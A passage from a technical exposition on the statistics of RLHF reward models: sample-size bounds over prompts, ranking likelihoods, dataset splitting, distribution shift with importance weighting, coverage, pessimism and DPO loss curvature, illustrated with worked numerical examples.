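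The standard theorem therefore holds with the number of prompts in place of n, if every prompt has equal weight. With 5,000 prompts, the bound on the excess risk is 0.57 for the earlier linear scores with B = 3. Treating the 180,000 pairs as independent would wrongly give 0.095.

The block argument gives no credit for having 36 comparisons per prompt instead of one. Bernstein's inequality gives some credit, because it uses the variance v of a block's average loss. If no model in a finite class of M models has a larger variance than v, then with probability at least 1 − δ every gap is at most

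√(2v log(2M/δ)/N) + 2B log(2M/δ)/(3N).

More comparisons per prompt reduce v. The first term is the same as if n were the effective sample size, and the second depends only on the number of prompts. With a million models, B = 3 and a standard deviation of 0.443 for a single loss, the bound for the 5,000 prompts is 0.028. Hoeffding's inequality applied to the same blocks gives 0.25.

### More prompts or more responses

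*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses Bernstein's inequality over prompts to separate errors that shrink with the number of prompts from errors that shrink with the total number of responses. In its setting, each response has a noisy numerical reward. One method fits the rewards directly and the other fits the differences between rewards for the same prompt, both by minimising squared loss.

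Suppose there are N prompts with K responses each, the candidate functions take values between −F and F, and the observed rewards lie between −R and R with noise variance σ². For a finite class of M functions, the bound on the mean squared error of the pairwise method, after subtracting each prompt's average, is

(8/3) · [7F²/N + (12σ² + 8FR)/(NK)] · log(2M/δ).

For example, with F = R = 1, σ² = 0.25, a million functions, δ = 0.05 and nine responses to each of 5,000 prompts, the bound is 0.077. Unlimited responses to the same prompts would reduce it only to 0.065, while doubling the number of prompts would halve it to 0.038. A function can be accurate on the prompts in the dataset but wrong on others, and more responses to the same prompts do not reveal this.

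For linear functions, by contrast, the pairwise bound has no term that depends on the number of prompts alone, provided there are enough prompts to cover the relevant features. A linear function uses the same weights for every prompt, so weights estimated from many responses to familiar prompts also apply to new ones. But the theorem assumes that, given the prompts and responses, the noise in each reward is independent of the noise in the others. If one labeller misreads a prompt and misjudges all nine responses, the errors are not independent and do not average out as independent errors would.

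Lee and colleagues also trained linear scorers on 800 prompts, with between 2 and 512 responses per prompt and rewards from three existing reward models. With 64 or more responses per prompt, the pairwise method chose significantly better responses to new prompts than the method that fitted rewards directly. The number of training prompts was fixed, so the experiment does not show whether adding prompts would have helped more than adding responses.

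The paper leaves the Bradley–Terry model with logistic loss to future work, so the separation applies to this loss only by analogy. The analogy is plausible because both losses are averages over prompts, but the constants do not carry over.

### Full rankings and separate pairs

Splitting a ranking into pairs treats the pairs as independent when they are not. Pairs from a single ranking can never form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, independent labels with the Bradley–Terry probabilities would form a cycle 13% of the time.

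The Plackett–Luce model gives a probability to the whole ranking instead. It assumes that the labeller chooses each response as the best with probability proportional to its e^(r*), then chooses the best of the rest in the same way, and so on. For two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model. In the example, the probability of the ranking A, B, C is 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486, while the product of the three pair probabilities is 0.471.

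Zhu and colleagues compare maximum likelihood for full rankings with the method used for InstructGPT, which splits each ranking into pairs. They assume the Plackett–Luce model holds and that rewards are linear in known features. Both estimators converge to the true weights. The pairwise estimator converges because every pair within a Plackett–Luce ranking follows the Bradley–Terry model, so the true reward still minimises the expected loss on each pair. But the full likelihood also uses the dependence between pairs, and its estimates have lower variance in large samples.

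When all responses are equally good, we can calculate the difference exactly. The table shows how many independently labelled pairs of the same responses would give estimates with the same variance as those from one ranking.

| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Worth when split into pairs | Worth with the full likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 15 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| 9 | 36 | 10.8 | 12.3 |

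Splitting rankings of nine responses into pairs therefore requires about 14% more rankings to reach the same precision as the full likelihood. In a simulation with three features and between 10 and 500 rankings, Zhu and colleagues also found that the full likelihood gave a smaller error, and that the gap was wider for nine responses than for four.

Their finite-sample bounds seem to favour splitting, because the bound on squared error has a factor of K⁴ for the full likelihood but not for split pairs. They attribute the difference to a loose analysis of the full likelihood. In both bounds n is the number of rankings, so 36 pairs from one ranking do not count as 36 independent observations.

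Splitting rankings into pairs has an advantage if people do not rank from the top down. Suppose a labeller repeatedly removes the response that seems worst, picking each remaining response with probability proportional to e^(−r*). Every pair still follows the Bradley–Terry model, so split pairs still recover the true rewards. But the whole ranking no longer follows the Plackett–Luce model, and fitting that model generally gives slightly wrong scores, however many rankings there are, so the 14% saving may not be worth the risk.

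### One prompt, one batch

Dependence between comparisons can also interfere with training. InstructGPT's reward model overfit in a single pass when all the pairs were shuffled into one dataset. With nine responses to a prompt, each response could contribute to eight separate weight updates, so one pass was rather like several passes through the same responses.

The team instead put all the pairs from a prompt into a single batch element. The network scores each response once, and a single update uses all the prompt's comparisons. The update raises or lowers a response's score according to whether it won more or fewer comparisons than the model predicted. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that this prevented the overfitting, greatly improved validation accuracy and loss, and required less computation.

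Batching leaves the pairs and their labels unchanged, so it does not increase the effective sample size. The improvement came from how training used the same data.

### Splitting by prompt

If a developer randomly assigns pairs to training and test sets, pairs from the same ranking can end up in both, and the fitted model is then not independent of the test set. For example, if the training set contains A over B and B over C, those labels already imply the test label, A over C.

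Suppose a developer holds out 10% of the pairs from rankings of nine responses. About 73% of the held-out labels then follow directly from two training labels. If the labellers had ranked the responses at random, a model that memorised the training data, inferred those labels and guessed the rest would still be about 87% accurate on the held-out pairs, but only 50% accurate on new prompts.

All comparisons from a prompt should therefore go into the same part of the dataset. The InstructGPT team split by user, so that near-duplicate prompts from the same person could not end up in both the training and test sets. If the reward model has to predict new labellers' choices, the test should also use labellers who contributed nothing to training. Test comparisons from the same prompt are still correlated, so the standard error should be calculated from the prompt averages.

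### Comparisons collected in rounds

When developers use earlier labels to choose later pairs, the comparisons remain dependent even after splitting by prompt. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) study this kind of data collection in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*. In each round, they fit a preference model to all the labels so far, use it to obtain two policies, and collect new comparisons between the policies' responses. In their experiment, a policy trained over three rounds beat the best policy trained on a fixed dataset in 78% of comparisons, although the same model judged these comparisons and supplied the training labels.

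Averages can be misleading when earlier labels affect data collection. Suppose labellers are evenly split between A and B. A developer asks for one label, stops if A loses, and asks for a second if A wins. A's expected share of the wins is 37.5%. But the number of wins for A minus half the number of labels still has an expected value of zero, because each new label favours A with probability ½ whatever came before.

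The running total of wins minus half the number of labels is a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value. Martingale arguments require each label's assumed probability to be correct given the past, but don't require the pairs to be independent.

The earlier proof for a finite class containing r*, which multiplied together square roots of probability ratios, can be adapted in this way. Once the developer has chosen pair i, the expected square root is 1 − hᵢ²/2, where hᵢ² is the squared Hellinger distance for that pair. Dividing each square root by its expectation gives a running product that is a martingale with expectation 1. Markov's inequality and the union bound then show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the empirical minimiser satisfies

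(1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ² ≤ 2 log(M/δ)/n.

The right-hand side is the same as for independent comparisons, so it is still 0.0034 in the earlier example with a million models. Ye and colleagues use a similar argument to bound the squared errors in a preference model's predicted probabilities. The martingale inequality they cite holds for every sample size at once, so it remains valid even if the developer looks at the labels before deciding when to stop.

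The argument fails if earlier comparisons influence how a labeller judges the next pair, for instance through fatigue or changing standards. It also fails if we treat the pairs in a ranking as successive labels, because A over B and B over C together determine the label for A and C. The whole ranking has to count as one step, with a likelihood such as Plackett–Luce.

The left-hand side of the bound is now an average over the pairs in the dataset, and those pairs may come from several policies. If the latest round supplied a tenth of the comparisons, the average squared distance in that round could reach 0.034 without violating the bound.

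## When the policy's responses differ from those that were compared

The bounds so far apply to comparisons like those in the dataset. Labellers usually compare responses from π₀, but during reinforcement learning the reward model has to score responses from the trained policy π. Suppose L₀(r) is the true risk when both responses in a pair come from π₀, and L_π(r) is the true risk when both come from π, with the same prompts and labellers. For a given r, more labels on responses from π₀ bring the empirical risk closer to L₀(r), but they don't change the difference between L_π(r) and L₀(r), which depends only on r and the two policies.

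The optimal policy under a KL penalty weights each response from π₀ by exp(r(x, y)/β), which *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) calls an exponential tilting of π₀. Training therefore tends to move the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates.

### When more labels of the old kind do not help

Ackermann and colleagues argue that standard training is inconsistent, meaning that even unlimited data would not lead to the right reward model. With unlimited comparisons of responses from π₀, training finds r°, which minimises L₀ within the reward class. The policy then moves to π. The most accurate reward model for the new responses is r_π, which minimises L_π within the same class, so

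L_π(r°) ≥ L_π(r_π).

They conclude that after the first policy update, the fitted reward model no longer converges to the one needed for training, and that it also generally pushes the policy in an incorrect direction.

The inequality follows from the definition of r_π, but the two sides can be equal. Ruling out equality requires misspecification as well as a changed distribution, and Ackermann and colleagues do assume that the true human reward generally lies outside the class. Suppose instead that r* is in the class and generates the labels, and that π₀ can produce every pair that π can. Then r* minimises both L₀ and L_π. Any other minimiser of L₀ has the same score differences as r* on all these pairs, so it also minimises L_π, and standard training is consistent.

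In this case we can also bound the damage from finite data. Let W be the largest factor by which the change of policy multiplies the probability of any pair. The excess risk is an average of divergences, which are never negative, so increasing a pair's probability by a factor of at most W gives

L_π(r) − L_π(r*) ≤ W · [L₀(r) − L₀(r*)].

With W = 256, an excess risk of 0.001 on the old pairs could become 0.256 on the new ones. Labelling more pairs from π₀ would reduce both. If π writes responses that π₀ never writes, W is infinite and the old labels may leave the scores of those responses undetermined.

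In the earlier example of scoring answers by length, the class is misspecified because it contains only functions of the form w × length, while the short, medium and long answers have true rewards of 0, 2 and 1. If π₀ writes the three equally often, the best weight is 0.43. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy under that weight writes the long answer 98.6% of the time and the medium one 1.4%. Nearly all pairs of different answers from this policy compare medium with long, and the best weight for them is −0.92. On these pairs, the weight of 0.43 has a true risk of 0.811, which is worse than giving every answer the same score, while the weight of −0.92 has a true risk of 0.596. Collecting more comparisons of answers from π₀ would not close this gap if all comparisons are weighted equally.

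However, switching to the new weight would make the policy worse. A weight of −0.92 correctly ranks the medium answer above the long one, but it ranks the short answer above both. The next policy would write the short answer almost every time, and its average true reward would fall from 1.01 to nearly 0. L_π covers only comparisons between the policy's current responses, so a reward model can have a low L_π and still badly misjudge the responses the policy will write next.

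### The two leftover terms

Ackermann and colleagues also compare the ordinary fit with one corrected for the new policy. With unlimited data, their upper bound on the ordinary fit's disadvantage is

[L_π(r°) − L₀(r°)] + [L₀(r_π) − L_π(r_π)].

They state that both brackets are positive whenever the two policies differ, "from the definition of the minimizers". The definitions guarantee only that the sum of the brackets is not negative. Suppose that r* is in the class, that 88.1% of labellers agree on each old pair, and that the new policy's responses are more alike, so only 73.1% agree. Both minimisers are then r*, and its true risk rises from 0.365 on the old pairs to 0.582 on the new ones. The first bracket is 0.217 and the second is −0.217, and they sum to zero because the ordinary fit has no disadvantage here.

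Both brackets can be positive under misspecification. In the length example they are 0.16 and 0.48. Their sum, 0.64, is an upper bound on the ordinary fit's disadvantage, and is about three times the actual value of 0.215. A positive upper bound does not prove that the ordinary fit is worse, and the paper claims only that the difference may remain nonzero as the dataset grows.

### Importance weighting

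One remedy is to ask people to compare responses from π. Ackermann and colleagues propose to reuse the old labels instead. An expectation over pairs from π is a sum of losses, each multiplied by the pair's probability under π. Multiplying and dividing each term by the pair's probability under π₀ turns this into an expectation over old pairs:

L_π(r) = E₀[w · loss], where w = π(y⁺ | x)π(y⁻ | x)/(π₀(y⁺ | x)π₀(y⁻ | x)).

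The probabilities of the prompt and the label cancel, since changing the policy affects neither. The developer can compute w for every comparison in the dataset because both policies are language models, which assign a probability to any text. Minimising the weighted average of the losses then targets r_π. The formula requires π₀ to assign nonzero probability to every response that π can write, as any language model with an untruncated output distribution does.

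Suppose π₀ writes cautious answers 90% of the time and bold ones 10%, and reinforcement learning reverses these shares. Pairs of two bold answers make up 1% of the old comparisons and 81% of the new ones, so each has a weight of 81. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, about 100 would carry 81% of the total weight. A common estimate of the effective sample size is n divided by the average squared weight. That average is 66 here, so the effective sample size is about 150.

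Theorem 1 in the paper extends the standard bound to the weighted fit, which we write r̂_w. If no loss exceeds C and no weight exceeds W, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

L_π(r̂_w) − L_π(r_π) ≤ 4W·Rₙ(F) + WC√(2 log(2/δ)/n).

The proof is the same as in the unweighted case, except that the loss can be up to W times as large and can change up to W times as fast with the score difference. Both terms therefore grow by a factor of W.

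Even a modest change of policy can make W large. Suppose the new policy generates 16 responses from π₀ and keeps the one with the highest score. It can keep a particular response only if that response is among the 16, which is at most 16 times as likely as getting it in a single draw. A pair's weight can therefore reach 16 × 16 = 256. For the earlier linear scores with B = 3 and 10,000 comparisons, the bound rises from 0.40 to about 103 nats, although the loss cannot exceed about 6. Returning the bound to 0.40 would require 256² times as many comparisons, or about 655 million.

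The typical noise is smaller than the maximum weight suggests. If individual responses are rare and there are no ties, the average squared weight for best-of-16 pairs is (256/31)² ≈ 68, so the standard error of the weighted loss grows by a factor of roughly 8. Even so, 10,000 weighted comparisons give only about as much precision as 150 unweighted ones.

Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further. If the KL divergence from π₀ reaches 20 nats, the geometric mean of the probability ratio over the new policy's responses is e²⁰, or about 485 million. A dataset of ordinary size would contain hardly any responses typical of such a policy, and weighting cannot replace the missing labels.

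### What the experiments tested

Ackermann and colleagues first tried the method on a problem with a single prompt and responses that were points in a square. The reward model, a network with four hidden units, was too small to represent the true reward. Under standard training, the policy's true reward rose and then fell. Retraining the reward model with the exact weights after every 200,000 samples brought the policy close to the optimum in three stages.

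For the language-model experiments, the researchers generated 278,496 pairs of responses and labelled them with a reward model of eight billion parameters instead of people. The labelling model always chose the response it scored higher, so the labels had no Bradley–Terry noise. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests. After every 100,000 samples of reinforcement learning, they retrained a smaller reward model on the same labels with new weights. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the labelling model preferred the policy's response to a reference answer.

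| Task and language model | Standard training | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, with standard deviations between 1.7 and 2.9 points, and the others are single runs. Longer training does not explain the large gains on summaries, since the two-stage version used 200,000 samples and standard training used 300,000. In a separate run with GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4% with three stages.

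These results provide little evidence about Theorem 1, because the language-model experiments did not use the exact weights. To reduce the weights' variance, the researchers put a mixture of 90% old and 10% new probability in the denominator, which caps the ratio at 10, and then raised the result to the power 0.001. As a result, no comparison could have a weight above 1.0023, and a pair whose probability had fallen by a factor of e¹⁰⁰ would still have a weight of about 0.90. Training with these weights minimises an objective much closer to L₀ than to L_π.

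The method also changes the KL penalty to penalise distance from the latest policy at each stage, instead of from π₀. In an ablation on summaries with one run per variant, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons. Changing only the KL reference, with the original reward model, raised this to 67.5%, and the full two-stage method reached 68.6%. The weighted reward model added about one point, which is less than the variation between runs. A third stage raised the win rate to 71.7%, but it also moved the KL reference again. Weakening the original penalty did not match the full method, so moving the reference seems to do more than loosen the constraint.

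### Coverage

A low true risk matters because it should lead to a good policy. Zhu and colleagues study how much true reward the policy loses when the reward is linear in known features. Let u be the average feature vector of a policy's responses, minus some fixed reference vector. The policy's average true reward is w* · u plus a constant that is the same for all policies. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in the reward model's estimate is

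|(ŵ − w*) · u| ≤ s · √(uᵀS⁻¹u),

where s, the root-mean-square error in the compared pairs' score differences, and S, the matrix of their feature differences, are as in the earlier bound for a linear reward model. The square root on the right is the coverage coefficient. Suppose a policy differs from the reference by one unit of some feature, and only one comparison in a thousand tests that feature, by comparing responses one unit apart. The coefficient is then √1000 ≈ 32, and an error of 0.45 on the compared pairs allows an error of 14 points in the policy's value.

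The reference vector is needed because comparisons measure only differences between responses. If all responses share a feature, no comparison tests it. Without a reference vector, the coefficient would then be infinite, even though the feature cannot affect which response is best. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

Unlike W, the coverage coefficient does not depend on whether the dataset contains the policy's own responses. A response that π₀ would almost never write is well covered if comparisons between other responses show how its features affect the reward. This advantage depends on the reward being linear in those features. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a similar guarantee that an algorithm performs nearly as well as any target policy that the data cover.

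*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* instead measures coverage by the chi-squared divergence, which equals the average squared probability ratio minus 1. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the reward model's average absolute error under the new policy is at most its root-mean-square error on the training responses times the square root of the average squared ratio. For individual best-of-16 responses, that square root is 2.9, so if the root-mean-square error is 0.45, the average absolute error can be as large as 1.3. The paper separates the divergence into parts due to new responses and new prompts. The importance weights above leave out the second part because they assume that the prompts stay the same.

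### How a greedy policy fails

A policy is greedy if it always writes the response with the highest fitted score. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options in which this policy loses at least 0.1 in expected true reward at every n above 1. The true weights on two features are −1 and 0.1. (A third feature, which is zero for every option, only serves to make the weights add up to zero.)

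| Option | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | −0.9 | n − 1 with B |
| B | 1, 0 | −1 | n − 1 with A, one with C |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | one with B |
| D | 0, 1 | 0.1 | none |

The many comparisons between A and B determine the second weight, but the first depends on a single label between B and C. That label favours B with probability 0.269. When it does, with the paper's cap of 2 on the length of the weight vector and a large n, the fitted scores are about 1.46 for A, 1.36 for B, 0 for C and 0.1 for D. The greedy policy then chooses A, whose true reward is 1.0 lower than D's.

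The printed proof covers only n above 500, but a direct check shows that the result also holds for smaller n and that 0.1 is conservative. Whenever the first fitted weight is positive, A scores above D and B scores above C, so the greedy policy chooses A or B. Because of the cap, a very one-sided vote for A over B can push the first weight below zero even when the lone label favours B. The probability of such a vote is highest with six votes, at 2.1%. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.269 × 0.979 × 1, or 0.26, for every n above 1.

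As in the earlier three-response example, the loss persists however large n is, because labellers compare B with C only once. If they compared them 20 times, a majority would favour the wrong option less than 1% of the time. Zhu and colleagues note that their analysis suggests an active strategy of this kind, in which developers choose the pairs whose feature differences the existing comparisons cover least.

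### Pessimism

When new labels are unavailable, a developer can still take account of which estimates are uncertain. The pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues considers all weight vectors that are plausible given the comparisons and assigns each policy the lowest value that any of them implies. Up to a small regularisation term, this value is

ŵ · u − f · √(uᵀS⁻¹u),

where f is an upper limit on s that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The method then picks the policy with the highest such value.

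If the true weights are among the plausible ones, the pessimistic value never exceeds the true value. The chosen policy's true value is therefore at least the pessimistic value of the best policy, which is at most 2f times the best policy's coverage coefficient below its true value. The regret is bounded by

2f · √(uᵀS⁻¹u), with u for the best policy only.

The data doesn't need to cover bad policies well, because poor coverage lowers their pessimistic values. Greedy selection doesn't lower scores where coverage is poor, and it favors options whose scores are too high.

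Labellers never see D in the example, but their comparisons of A with B provide information about the feature that separates D from C. With 10,000 comparisons, D's fitted advantage over C has a standard error of about 0.02. The first weight has a standard error of about 2.5 because only one label provides information about it. Subtracting two standard errors from each estimate leaves D at about 0.06 and puts A and B well below zero, so the pessimistic policy chooses D. Zhu and colleagues prove that this policy's regret in this problem shrinks like 1/√n.

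They also prove that no method can do much better in general. If the coverage coefficient is at most Λ and n is large enough, any method has a regret of at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem with d features. The pessimistic bound depends on Λ, d and n in the same way, but it also contains the factor 1/γ from the curvature of the loss, which is about 400 at B = 3, so the matching rates do not make the bound a useful numerical guarantee.

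The exact method is impractical for neural networks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty in RLHF plays a similar role by keeping the policy close to responses that the data cover. It is a rough substitute because it penalizes equally rare responses by the same amount, whether their scores are certain or guesses. Suppose the reference policy writes A, B, C and D equally often, which earns −0.45 on average. With β = 1 and the misleading fit, the optimal policy still writes A or B 80% of the time and earns −0.74.

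### Regret and clear preferences

Luo and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the regret of a greedy policy is at most a constant times (ε²)^(1/3). Here ε² is the squared error in the scores, summed over all responses to a prompt and averaged over prompts.

The bound improves if people have clear preferences. This requires that, for every t between 0 and ½, the probability that the best response beats a given alternative is at most ½ + t on no more than a fraction c·t^(α/(1−α)) of prompts. A larger α makes close preferences rarer. With α = 0.5 and c = 1, for example, the probability is at most 60% on no more than a tenth of prompts. Under this condition, the regret is at most a constant times (ε²)^(1/(3−2α)), and the exponent rises from ⅓ towards 1 as α increases from 0 towards 1.

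A direct argument gives better exponents. Suppose the greedy policy picks a response that is D worse than the best one. The reward model must have scored that response at least as high as the best one, so its errors on the two responses add up to at least D, and D² is at most twice the squared error for that prompt. Mistakes with D > t therefore contribute at most 2ε²/t to the average regret, because D is less than D²/t. Mistakes with D ≤ t can happen only on prompts where the best two responses are within t of each other. The condition limits the share of such prompts to a constant times t^(α/(1−α)), so these mistakes contribute at most t times that bound. Choosing t to balance the two contributions gives a regret of order (ε²)^(1/(2−α)).

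| α | Bound of Luo and colleagues at ε² = 0.01 | Direct argument at ε² = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.046 |
| 0.9 | 0.022 | 0.015 |

These figures set all constants to 1, so only comparisons across rows and down columns are meaningful. Clear preferences help in both versions.

The condition is about the true rewards of the responses the policy chooses between, so developers cannot satisfy it by removing close pairs from the training data. It also fits language models poorly, because the best answer to a prompt usually has many paraphrases of almost equal value. Choosing one of these paraphrases loses little reward, but the prompt still counts as a near-tie under the theorem.

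Combining the regret bound with the reward-error rate for deep networks gives an even slower rate. For a twice-differentiable reward with ten inputs and α = 0.5, the leading term shrinks like n^(−1/14), ignoring logarithmic factors. The combined result also requires comparisons to connect every response adequately to the others. Under that assumption, the four-option failure cannot persist as n grows, because a fixed share of the comparisons would have to link {A, B} with the other options.

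### Training a policy directly on the comparisons

Some methods skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) as the score of a response and trains the policy itself with the cross-entropy loss. The policy generates no new responses during training, but it can still shift probability to responses that labellers never saw.

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, analyse a family of such methods. They compare the trained policy with a benchmark, the policy that minimises the expected loss on every pair, and assume that the policy class contains it. For DPO under the Bradley–Terry model, the benchmark is the optimal policy of the KL-penalised objective. Their bound on the KL divergence from the benchmark to the trained policy grows with the trained policy's excess risk and with a coverage constant,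 and shrinks as the curvature of the loss increases.

The coverage constant limits how much larger the squared error in the policy's log-probabilities can be on the benchmark's responses than on those in the dataset. If no response is more than 16 times as likely under the benchmark as in the data, the constant is at most 16. Like Zhu and colleagues' coefficient, it can be much smaller when shared features let the policy generalise. The curvature matters because a large error in a score difference may add little excess risk where the cross-entropy loss is nearly flat.

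Agarwal and colleagues compared the cross-entropy loss with a squared loss, which has the same curvature everywhere. They used the Reddit summarisation task, a language model with 770 million parameters, and a prompted Gemini model as judge. Under the cross-entropy loss, the summaries improved for about 2,000 steps and then became much worse. Under the squared loss, they improved at a similar rate and stayed good. By the end of training, the difference between the two responses' log-probability ratios had reached about 73 under the cross-entropy loss and about 5 under the squared loss. The measured curvatures were 0.0007 and 2, respectively.

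These measurements agree with the theory, but they do not show that curvature alone caused the collapse. The squared loss is lowest at a fixed, finite difference in score on every comparison, while the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so the squared loss also removes the pressure for scores to diverge. However, it recovers true rewards only if preference probabilities are linear in the difference in reward, which Agarwal and colleagues concede is less realistic than the Bradley–Terry model.
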